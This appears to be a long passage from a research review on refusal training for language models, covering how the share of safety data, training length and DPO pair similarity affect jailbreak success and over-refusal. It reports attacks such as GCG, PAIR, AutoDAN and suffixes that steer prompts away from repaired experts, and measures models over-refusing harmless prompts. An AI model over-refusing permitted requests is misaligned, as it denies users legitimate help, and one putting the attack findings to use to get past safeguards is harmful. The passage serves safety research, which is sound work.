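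In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) changed the share but kept the refusal data the same. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 5,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, sampled 64 answers to each, and had three automatic judges vote on whether each answer was harmful. They kept the 2,388 prompts that worked only some of the time. They then fine-tuned the model on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half, using one of the model's own safe answers to each prompt as the training target.

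For the second version of each model, they alternated the same jailbreak prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The refusal examples and their order stayed the same, but refusals made up half of the training data instead of all of it. They repeated the procedure on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Over-refusal in the table is the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

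| Training data | ASR, 8B | Over-refusal, 8B | ASR, 3B | Over-refusal, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest jailbreak prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Hardest, plus harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random jailbreak prompts | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Random, plus harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

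Adding harmless prompts raised ASR in all four comparisons, by 2 to 6 points, and cut over-refusal by 24 to 49 points. A larger share of refusals therefore went with a lower ASR, the opposite of what we would expect if a heavy emphasis on refusal weakened the model. Because the mixed models have a higher ASR but less over-refusal, the choice depends on how much a developer minds each kind of error, although Gupta and colleagues describe the mixed models' balance as strictly better.

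The mixed models also trained on twice as many prompts, which could have affected ASR. To check, Gupta and colleagues trained control models on ordinary harmless prompts alone. Doubling these prompts raised ASR from 12.8% to 13.6% on the 8B model and from 11.8% to 15.7% on the 3B model, so longer training on harmless data may account for part of the rise. The shorter run on harmless prompts lowered the 3B model's ASR from 20.1% to 11.8%, which shows how much ASR can change for reasons unrelated to refusals.

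In the mixed versions, using the hardest prompts as refusal examples gave a lower ASR than using random ones, but more over-refusal. Two mixtures with the same numbers of refusals and harmless prompts can therefore differ quite a lot in how they balance ASR against over-refusal.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also mixed general preference data with their safety data, in proportions from 0% to 100%. They compared models trained on datasets of equal total size, and models trained on equal amounts of safety data. In both comparisons, models trained on any mixture that included general data had a higher attack success rate than models trained on safety data alone. They recommend leaving general data out.

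That advice is risky for a developer who cares about over-refusal, because the amount of safety data a model can take before it over-refuses appears to vary widely between models. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained on safety data alone, refusal rates stayed fairly stable in three of their models, but Llama-3.1-70B refused more than 20% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench by about 4,000 samples. In further runs with up to 100,000 samples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of OR-Bench's safe prompts and 70% of the hard ones at 50,000 samples, while Qwen-2.5-72B stayed stable throughout. They counted refusals by matching keywords, so the exact rates are uncertain, but counting errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference between models.

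### When harmless examples lower the attack success rate

One set of results doesn't fit this pattern. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of their model on different parts of WildJailbreak, with and without the harmless prompts. They tested each version on direct requests from HarmBench, jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and DAN, a collection of jailbreak templates that people had written and shared online.

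| Part of WildJailbreak used | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, DAN | ASR, HarmBench | Refusal of harmless jailbreak-like prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | 1.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 5.7% | 54.4% |
| Jailbreak-style, harmful and harmless | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Jailbreak-style, harmful only | 1.0% | 44.3% | 32.1% | 54.8% |
| Direct, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
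| Direct, harmful only | 58.2% | 49.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |

On WildJailbreak's own jailbreaks, the two versions trained on jailbreak-style prompts did slightly better without the harmless examples. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues, who also trained and tested on WildJailbreak. But on DAN and HarmBench, leaving out the harmless examples raised ASR in every pair, and on DAN it more than doubled ASR in two of the three. On these two benchmarks, whose prompts were unfamiliar to the models, training on a larger share of refusals made the models easier to attack.

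A possible explanation is that harmless lookalikes force the model to respond to the request itself, which helps when the wording is new. The data that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues mixed with Egida would probably not have this effect, because it came from a separate dataset of general preferences. But this explanation is an inference, and Gupta and colleagues' results don't fully fit it. When they added harmless lookalikes to the 8B model's hardest prompts, ASR on a second set of jailbreaks, from the WildGuardMix dataset, rose from 0.3% to 2.9%.

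We also can't attribute Jiang and colleagues' result to the safety weight, because removing the harmless examples changed what the model could learn as well as how much its refusals counted. It probably also shortened training by making the training set smaller. A heavier weight on refusals would have left the harmless lookalikes in place. The DAN prompts are also a fixed set, not an adaptive attack.

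Over-refusal was easy to miss in these experiments. A model trained on all the harmful examples but none of the harmless ones refused 54.4% of harmless jailbreak-like prompts. On the safe prompts in XSTest, which are short, direct questions, it refused only 10.0%, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on the full mixture. A developer who used only XSTest would have concluded that the harmless examples barely reduced over-refusal.

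### Results under optimized attacks

Park and colleagues ran one test with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the white-box suffix search. To defend against GCG, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture with 30% refusals, and ASR fell from 15% to 2%. They did not test the 5% mixture under GCG, so the result doesn't show how the share of refusals affects robustness to this attack. They also don't state whether they reran the search on the tuned model or reused old suffixes, which would be a much weaker test.

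This model also refused other prompts less often. Its refusal rate fell from 88.5% to 66.1% on plainly toxic prompts and from 28.9% to 2.3% on the hard harmless prompts in OR-Bench. This is probably because it learned to refuse prompts that contain GCG's characteristic strings of odd text and to answer most others. When Park and colleagues trained the model against LogiBreak, an attack that rewrites requests in formal logic, ASR fell from 30% to zero, but the refusal rate on plainly toxic prompts also fell, to 59.3%.

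With past-tense refusals, the same 30% share had raised over-refusal on this model to 80.3%. Whether over-refusal rises or falls evidently depends on which prompts the model learns to refuse and how closely harmless prompts resemble them, not just on the share of refusals. The toxic-prompt result also shows that refusal data can make a model more compliant with harmful requests of a kind the data doesn't cover.

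Liang and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on OLMoE. Fine-tuning all of the model's parameters on refusals cut the attack success rate of three fixed jailbreak methods from between 53% and 90% to 1% or less. They then ran a white-box suffix search against the model. The search optimized the suffix to make the model comply, as GCG does, and also to steer the prompt away from the experts that RASA repairs.

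| Model | ASR under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Original | 85% |
| All parameters fine-tuned on refusals | 60% |
| RASA | 12% |

Ordinary refusal training helped against the adaptive attack, but far less than the results on fixed attacks suggested. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues made the fine-tuned model route jailbreak prompts to the same experts the original model had used. ASR under the three fixed attacks rose from 1% or less to between 39% and 46%. Much of the apparent safety therefore came from sending these prompts to different experts, while the experts that had produced the harmful answers were only partly repaired.

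The adaptive results come from one attack on one small model, and they compare training methods, not amounts of refusal data. Still, they agree with Nasr and colleagues' finding that a model with a near-zero ASR on fixed prompts can have a high ASR under a new search. If training on 60,000 safety examples made a model more vulnerable to optimized attacks than training on 20,000 did, a test with fixed prompts could easily miss the difference.

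### Whether the safety weight is responsible

The safety weight w, which here is the share of safety examples, rose from 0.07 to 0.19 in Tan and colleagues' experiment and from 0.05 to 0.30 in Park and colleagues'. The ratio of safety data to ordinary data therefore grew about threefold in the first experiment and about eightfold in the second, but other things changed along with w in both.

| Experiment | Safety examples | Share of mixture | Length of training | Attack prompts |
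|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, scaling | 2,000 to 60,000 | 1% to 29% | Increased | Fixed |
| Tan and colleagues | 20,000 to 60,000 | 7% to 19% | Increased | Fixed, no sophisticated attacks |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, amount | Up to 6,410 | 100% | Increased | Fixed, unseen templates |
| Park and colleagues, Llama and Qwen | 50 to 300 | 5% to 30% | Constant | Past-tense rewordings |
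| Gupta and colleagues, 8B | 1,194 | 100% to 50% | Doubled | Fixed |

Gupta and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing the weight on refusal training, because the refusal examples stayed the same. But they lowered those examples' share of the training data by adding new prompts, which taught the model something that a smaller multiplier on the refusal loss would not have.

The evidence for saturation is good. Returns diminished in models of different sizes and families, under both supervised and preference training, though the point where this happened ranged from about 2,000 examples to tens of thousands. The evidence for over-refusal is at least as good. It rose sharply in several independent experiments, most of all when the training data lacked harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The claim that a heavier safety weight by itself raises ASR has no comparable support. When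 researchers increased the share of refusals without removing harmless lookalikes, ASR on the attacks they had trained against fell or was already at zero. A rise under optimized attacks remains possible, because none of these groups both varied the weight alone and ran a new attack search against each model.

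## What happens to robustness as training goes on?

When developers train image classifiers to resist attacks, robustness on new images often peaks partway through training and then falls. Researchers call this robust overfitting. It is much less clear whether refusal training has the same problem. In the closest study of a language model, the attack success rate (ASR) rose later in training. But that model had started out refusing every request, including harmless ones, so the rise may just reflect the model beginning to answer requests.

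### Robust overfitting in image classifiers

An attack on an image classifier changes the pixels so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but the classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training prepares for this by solving

minimize over θ: sum over training images of the largest ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) for δ in Δ

θ stands for the parameters of the classifier f, y is the correct label, ℓ is the loss and Δ is the set of allowed changes δ. The usual way to look for the worst δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss and returns to Δ whenever a step leaves it. Adversarial training therefore has an inner step that attacks the current model and an outer step that updates the model to resist the attack.

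In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) ran this kind of training to the end on several image datasets. They measured robust test error, the share of test images a model gets wrong under a PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they reduced the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on the attacked training images kept falling. The same thing happened on the other datasets.

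| Dataset | Best robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

These figures are for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. When Rice and colleagues limited the total size of the change instead, error rose by between 1 and 6 points on the three smaller datasets and from 63.0% to 94.8% on ImageNet. The attacks were adaptive, so the decline in robustness isn't a result of replaying old attacks.

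Ordinary training of large networks rarely has this problem, and developers often train for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues tried to fix it by lowering the learning rate more gradually, but this only smoothed the curve and worsened the best result. Larger networks had lower robust error overall, but their robustness still declined after peaking.

### Why early stopping matched newer methods

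The simplest remedy is to keep an earlier checkpoint of the model. Doing this accounts for much of the progress that researchers had credited to better algorithms. One respected method, TRADES, penalizes a classifier for changing its prediction when an image is attacked. Its robust error on CIFAR-10 was reported as 43.4%, apparently a large improvement over plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%. They then took the best checkpoint from plain PGD training and got 42.3%, using the same network design and test attack as the reported TRADES result.

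Choosing the checkpoint that does best on the test set makes the result look better than it should, so Rice and colleagues also held out 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training. With a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the best checkpoint's 46.7%. Other standard remedies for overfitting did less well when training ran to the end. Hiding a patch of each training image gave an error of 48.8%, blending pairs of images gave 49.1%, and two kinds of penalty on large parameters gave 53.0% and 55.2%.

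Only one addition clearly improved on early stopping. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and the best checkpoint reached 40.2%. In this setting, more training on the same images reduced robustness, while adding images improved it. Studies of refusal training that increase the number of examples and steps together could be mixing two opposite effects.

### Two proposed causes

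*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decline in robustness to the training labels. A standard label is "one-hot", meaning that it assigns 100% probability to one class and none to the others. This suits a clear photograph, but some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack can push them right up to it. Training a network to be fully confident about such an image is a bit like training it on a wrong label. Dong and colleagues argue that the network eventually memorizes these labels and becomes less robust on new images as a result.

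Two observations support their account. Robust overfitting did not occur when the allowed changes were small, as expected if small changes bring few images near a boundary. Dong and colleagues also trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean identical order), so the hard images are hard because of what they contain, not because of chance in one training run.

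Dong and colleagues then tried a remedy that allows less confident predictions by penalizing departures from a running average of the network's past predictions for each image. On CIFAR-10, the drop in robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints shrank from 7.7 percentage points to 1.0. The best checkpoint's robust accuracy also rose from 47.7% to 50.6% under a stronger set of attacks. Limiting confidence clearly helps, but possibly for reasons unrelated to bad labels, so this result alone doesn't show that bad labels cause the drop.

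Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion by removing training images shortly before overfitting normally begins. Overfitting still occurred when they removed images with a high loss under attack, but disappeared when they removed images with a low loss. Most of the harm came from images whose loss had started higher and dropped after the learning rate fell. Yu and colleagues suggest that as the network gets more robust, the attack becomes too weak to make these images difficult, and that further training on them does damage. Raising the loss on low-loss images, instead of removing them, also eliminated the overfitting.

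The two accounts differ on which images cause the overfitting, but they may partly describe the same images at different points in training. An image that is hard at first will have a low loss once the network has memorized it, and Yu and colleagues' procedure would then remove it. Yu and colleagues also found that removing high-loss images didn't prevent overfitting. That is harder to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' account, because it should have removed many of the images with misleading labels.

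### When more data hurts

Both of these explanations concern repeated training on the same images. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied larger training sets instead. They proved that, for some very simple classifiers, adversarial training on more examples leads to more errors on ordinary, unattacked test data. The theorems therefore concern a cost of adversarial training and don't directly predict a loss of robustness.

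One of their examples shows the mechanism. Points lie at whole-number positions along a horizontal line, with one class μ above the line and the other μ below it. The classifier sorts points by whether they are above or below a boundary, whose height can vary from position to position. During training, an adversary can move each point by up to ε in each direction.

At a position with no training data, the boundary stays at height zero and classifies both points correctly. Suppose ε is greater than 2μ and an upper-class training point appears there. To keep this point on the correct side wherever the adversary moves it, the boundary has to drop to μ − ε, which is below −μ. The lower-class point at the same position is now above the boundary, so the classifier gets it wrong. Each newly covered position adds another mistake, so the expected error rises with every extra training example. If ε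 is less than 2μ, the error is zero however much data there is.

Min and colleagues' other theorem uses a more standard model. Two equally likely classes, y = 1 and y = −1, have normal distributions with means μ and −μ. The classifier multiplies the input x by a weight w of limited size, the loss is −y · w · x, and the adversary can shift x by up to ε. The theorem, which also covers inputs with many coordinates, has three cases:

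- If ε is small compared with μ, more data always reduces the test loss.
- If ε is at least as large as μ, the test loss eventually rises as data is added.
- If ε is slightly smaller than μ, the test loss falls, then rises, then falls again. With several coordinates, this case also requires the ratio of mean to standard deviation to be the same in each.

The last case is doubtful. If u is the average of y · x over the training set, the average worst-case loss is ε|w| − u · w, which is lowest at w = 0 whenever u lies between −ε and ε. In that range, Min and colleagues' formula gives w its largest allowed size and the wrong sign. If we use w = 0 there, the test loss still eventually rises when ε is greater than μ, because u settles near μ and the classifier no longer separates the classes. But when ε is less than μ, the test loss only falls. Min and colleagues did find a rise followed by a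 fall in a simulation with a different loss, which counts mistakes, so the pattern may exist in other settings.

In refusal training, the nearest equivalent of these errors is over-refusal. Suppose an attacker can change a harmful prompt by more than the distance between harmful and harmless prompts. A model that learns to refuse every prompt the attacker could produce this way will also refuse some harmless prompts, and each new harmful training example may increase their number. This is only an analogy, since nobody has shown that real prompts satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

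### A language model followed through training

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, came closest to repeating Rice and colleagues' experiment on a language model. They used R2D2, the adversarial training method that Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench. R2D2 maintains a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step, it updates eight of them against the current model with a short Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) search, which serves the same purpose as PGD in adversarial training on images. Training then makes the harmful replies that these prompts aim for less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. It also continues on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

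Lan and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral-7B, an open base model, for 500 steps. For comparison, they trained a second copy on ordinary conversations alone. They tested several checkpoints of each on a fixed attack set and on the safe prompts in XSTest. Three people also graded answers to 60 harmless requests without knowing which checkpoint had produced them. For three of the R2D2 checkpoints, Lan and colleagues ran new attack searches on 400 HarmBench requests with GCG and with AutoDAN, which looks for natural-sounding prompts.

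| Measurement on the R2D2 model | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, fixed attack set | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| ASR, adaptive GCG | 0% | – | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| ASR, adaptive AutoDAN | 0% | – | 15.8% | 27.0% |
| Refusal of safe XSTest prompts | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% |
| Harmless requests with a fully helpful answer | 0% | – | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Harmless requests with an answer at least partly helpful | 0% | – | 63.3% | 86.7% |

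The attack success rate rose between steps 50 and 500 under every attack. The fixed attack set greatly understated the change. A developer who relied on it would have thought the model at step 250 was still almost completely robust, when a new GCG search could break it on two requests in five.

The model had perfect scores at step 50, but it also refused all 60 harmless requests, so those scores are not a sign of success. By step 500, it was about as useful as the comparison model, with 15 fully helpful answers out of 60 against 13. It also did better on the fixed attack set, where the comparison model's ASR was 57.8%. But Lan and colleagues didn't run adaptive attacks on the comparison model, so we don't know how much of this advantage would remain after a new search for attacks.

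Training with R2D2 for 500 steps doesn't always cause the late rise in ASR. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same base model for the same number of steps, with the same pool size, and reported an ASR under GCG of less than 6%. Their model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model. The two versions differ in at least two ways. Lan and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They also gave each of the two refusal losses a weight of 0.5, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' published formula gives each a weight of 1.

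In this comparison, the heavier safety weight went with the lower ASR, the opposite of what we would expect if a heavy weight made models easier to attack. The evidence is weak, though, because the training methods and attack settings also differed, and Lan and colleagues trained only one R2D2 model.

### Overfitting or a trade-off?

Robust overfitting means robustness on unseen data falls while the adversarial training loss keeps improving. Lan and colleagues mainly measured ASR, over-refusal and usefulness, which don't show whether R2D2 was still improving on its own training pool.

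A trade-off between refusing and answering explains the results at least as well as overfitting does. When a model that refused everything starts to answer harmless requests, it will probably also answer some harmful ones, unless it has learned to tell the two apart very reliably.

A rough calculation supports this reading. It subtracts the percentage of safe XSTest prompts the model refused from the percentage of attacks it resisted. At step 50, the model resisted every adaptive GCG attack and refused every safe prompt, so the difference was zero. At step 250, it resisted 58.5% of the attacks and refused 66.4% of the safe prompts, a difference of −8 points. At step 500, the figures were 38.7% and 22.8%, a difference of +16 points. On the fixed attack set, the difference grew from zero to 30 points and then to 52. If anything, the model got better at refusing selectively as training went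 on.

This comparison has limits. Resisting an attack isn't always the same as refusing, and the XSTest prompts were not optimized to cause refusals. An overfitted model could also improve somewhat and still be worse than it might have been. But when Lan and colleagues altered the model's internal activations at step 500, ASR on the fixed set returned to zero and refusal of safe prompts jumped to 96.8%, which is another sign of a trade-off.

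In Dong and colleagues' baseline on CIFAR-10, the image classifier's robust accuracy fell by 7.7 points between the best and final checkpoints, while its accuracy on unattacked images rose by only 1.1 points. The R2D2 model also lost robustness, but it went from answering none of the harmless requests to giving at least partly helpful answers to most of them.

The idea is even harder to apply to ordinary refusal training, because developers train on a fixed collection of prompts and never search for inputs that break the current model. Dong and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both found that robust overfitting disappeared when the attacks used in training were weak. But Yu and colleagues tested each classifier on attacks of the same strength as those it had trained on, while a model with ordinary refusal training faces no attacks in training and possibly very strong ones afterwards. The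 finding therefore doesn't show that ordinary refusal training is safe from the problem. Such a model can still overfit in more familiar ways, for example by learning the wording of its training prompts, but the image studies are not evidence that it does.

### Longer training without an adversarial step

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how robustness changes as language models go through further ordinary training. The researchers attacked successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers used supervised fine-tuning, then Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that can be checked automatically. The researchers also compared Qwen3-4B with SafeRL, a version that had received extra reinforcement learning for safety. They ran three attacks, GCG,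 PAIR and JailBroken (which applies ready-made templates), for up to ten steps per HarmBench request.

| Model | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR | ASR, JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Tulu 3 was most robust after its first stage of training and became easier to attack after that. But the later stages aimed at more than safety, so this doesn't show that more refusal training was harmful. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO overfitted to a fixed set of preferences containing few attacks, and that the rewards in the last stage put too little weight on refusals. They did not test either explanation.

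The Qwen comparison is more relevant because the additional training was meant to improve safety. ASR under GCG nearly doubled, while ASR under PAIR fell by 23 points. This is the reverse of what Sheshadri and colleagues found. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to SafeRL's training on attacks written in natural language, which did not cover the strange strings that GCG finds.

There are several reasons for caution about the GCG result:

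- Ten steps with 128 candidate prompts each is about 0.5% of GCG's default search. The result shows that SafeRL breaks sooner, but a longer search might break both models equally often.
- An automatic judge graded a new reply at every step, and one flagged reply was enough to count a request as broken, so false positives may have raised one model's ASR more than the other's.
- The ten repetitions were repeated attacks on the same two models. They don't show whether another round of the same safety training would have the same effect.
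- The comparison covers attacks only, so we can't tell whether SafeRL also refuses fewer harmless requests. If it does, a trade-off could explain part of the rise here as well.

It also compares only two models, one with the extra training and one without, so it doesn't show whether ASR rises steadily as safety training continues or first falls and then rises, as robust test error does.

Longer training can also change a model's behaviour on prompts unrelated to the training data. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RAISED* while training Gemma-4-12B to ignore prompt injections. They compared the trained model's token-by-token predictions with the original model's on 500 harmless questions. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both moved the predictions away from the original model's, and more training moved them further.

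A third method, which trained the model to match its own original predictions, kept the change 29 to 55 times smaller. Dhouib and colleagues did not show that these shifts make a model less useful, and resisting injections is a different task from refusing harmful requests. But their result means that extra training steps can keep changing a model where the training loss doesn't measure the effect, possibly including on the unusual inputs that optimized attacks find.

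### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test for robust overfitting by holding out some harmful requests from R2D2 training and running new attack searches on both the training and held-out requests at every checkpoint. If the model is overfitting, ASR should keep falling on the training requests while it rises on the held-out ones. If the model is only trading robustness for less over-refusal, ASR should rise on both groups as over-refusal falls.

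Robustness tests should use strong attacks as well as the short search from training, because a model can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which it learns to resist the weak attack it trains on but remains defenceless against stronger ones. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports a case in a language model trained on one-step attacks on its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its input tokens. Its loss was 1.20 under the training attack and 24.70 under a ten-step attack. R2D2 uses only five GCG steps each time it updates a prompt, although the prompts stay in the pool and can improve over many updates. If the model resisted those five steps but failed under a long search on the same training requests, a weak training attack would be the more likely cause.

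| Explanation | ASR on training requests | ASR on held-out requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust overfitting | Keeps falling | Rises | Need not change |
| Trade-off | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Catastrophic overfitting | Low under the training attack, high under stronger ones | High under stronger attacks | Need not change |

More than one of these could happen at once, so it would also help to compare checkpoints at the same level of over-refusal. Researchers could adjust the system prompt until the checkpoints at steps 250 and 500 refused the same share of safe prompts, then attack both again. If their ASRs matched, the original difference would have come from how readily each checkpoint refused. If the later checkpoint still had a higher ASR, it would have lost some ability to recognize attacks.

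The most useful addition to the evidence on ordinary refusal training would be a comparison of two runs, one with an adversarial inner step and one without, that use the same harmful requests, ordinary conversations and number of steps. If robustness declined only in the run with the adversarial step, that would point to the mechanism seen in image classifiers. A decline in both runs would need another explanation.

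Early stopping also needs more care with language models than with image classifiers. Robust test error penalizes a classifier that gives the same answer to every image, but ASR doesn't penalize a model that refuses every request. A developer who picked the R2D2 checkpoint with the lowest ASR would choose step 50 or step 100, when the model refused every safe XSTest prompt. It would be better to set a maximum rate of over-refusal and a minimum level of usefulness, then choose the checkpoint that meets both and has the lowest adaptive ASR on held-out requests. As with the image classifiers, the final ASR should come from a separate set of requests that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint.

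## Can training a model to refuse make it refuse less?

Training a model to refuse can make it refuse less, at least with some kinds of preference training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained two chat models solely to refuse harmful requests, and both refused far fewer of them afterwards. This happened because the training combined the Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) loss with pairs of answers that were too alike. Razin and colleagues tested plain requests, so their result doesn't by itself show that the models became easier to break with an optimized attack.

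### How the loss can improve while refusals become rarer

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred answer y⁺ and the dispreferred answer y⁻:

gap = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)

Because the reference model is fixed, the loss falls whenever the gap grows. The gap can grow because the preferred answer becomes more likely, or because both answers become less likely and the dispreferred one's probability falls by a larger factor. Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when the loss improves while the preferred answers become less likely on average. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so other answers must gain the probability that the preferred and dispreferred ones lose.

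Suppose a model can give only three answers to a harmful request: refusal A, refusal B and compliance. A training pair marks A as better than B. With β = 0.1 and the original model as the reference, two very different trained models have the same loss.

| | Refusal A | Refusal B | Compliance | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| After, refusals kept | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
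| After, refusals lost | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

In both results, A is about six times as likely as B, but the total chance of a refusal stays at 90% in one and falls to 35% in the other. The loss does not favor either result, so the outcome depends on how the model represents the three answers internally.

### Two chat models that became more compliant

Razin and colleagues started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. They took 435 requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe instructions, and had each model write two answers to every request. An automatic judge labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals counted as better. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them. They then trained each model with DPO for one pass over 85% of the pairs.

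| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training requests, and refusal fell by similar amounts on the held-out ones. The training data contained no ordinary requests, so the drop in refusal wasn't a tradeoff for more helpfulness. The safety weight was effectively 1 throughout, so the experiment can't show how changing it would affect refusal.

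In more than 70% of the training pairs, both answers were refusals, often with only slightly different wording. To check whether these pairs caused the drop in refusals, Razin and colleagues trained separate models on pairs with two refusals and on pairs with two non-refusals. The refusal rate fell in both cases, as it had with the full dataset.

This suggests one way that repeated refusal training could backfire. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time, two independent answers will both be refusals 64% of the time. At a refusal rate of 95%, both will be refusals 90% of the time. A developer who keeps generating pairs from the latest model would get more pairs of near-identical refusals as its refusal rate rose. This is an inference, because Razin and colleagues tested only one round. A developer could avoid the problem by discarding pairs in which both answers are of the same type.

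### Why similar answers cause the problem

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. It scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of this embedding with the token's vector. If y⁺ and y⁻ are single tokens with vectors W⁺ and W⁻, DPO pushes the hidden embedding in the direction W⁺ − W⁻. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common, so if both tokens express refusal, the push may do little to favour refusing. Any other token whose vector points in the direction W⁺ − W⁻ will also score higher.

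A model with just one internal number, u, can produce the three-answer example. Each answer has a firmness, which is 1 for refusal A, 2 for the sterner refusal B and −0.5 for compliance, and its score is its firmness times u. Training the model to prefer A to B lowers u, because A is less firm. If u falls by 1.6, A's score drops by 1.6 and B's by 3.2, while the score for compliance rises by 0.8. Converting the scores into probabilities gives 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, as in the last row of the example. The training pair only compared two refusals, but the model learned to be less firm in general.

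Razin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained small models on one prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 0.40 in the first five steps. By step 25, however, most of the probability had moved to other forms of "no", such as the same word with a space in front. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" itself was 0.84 higher after 100 steps than at the start, despite a dip along the way. These runs show that training on similar answers can push a model towards the opposite meaning, at least temporarily. In the refusal experiment, the damage was still present when training ended, but training lasted only about 12 updates.

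*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes another proposed cause, the squeezing effect, in which lowering a rejected answer's probability moves that probability to answers that were already likely. But this explanation relies on a simplified model that keeps the hidden embedding fixed, and Razin and colleagues proved that the preferred answer can never lose probability in that model. A full explanation therefore has to include changes in the embedding.

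For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings the model produces at each token of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the dispreferred answer. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts that training on them will cause more displacement. The derivation assumes that training can change each hidden embedding directly, which isn't true of a real network, so the prediction needed testing. Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from a general preference dataset by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other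 did not predict displacement.

### Filtering pairs or adding a supervised term

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the loss of refusals. One was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, using averages of the embeddings instead of sums so that the lengths of the answers wouldn't distort the ranking. Another was to keep all the pairs and add a supervised term that directly rewards the preferred answer:

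L = L_DPO − λ · log π(y⁺ | x)

They also tried "gold" pairs, which are human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal. The table shows the average change in the log probability of the preferred answers.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO plus supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
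| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger gain than with the supervised term |

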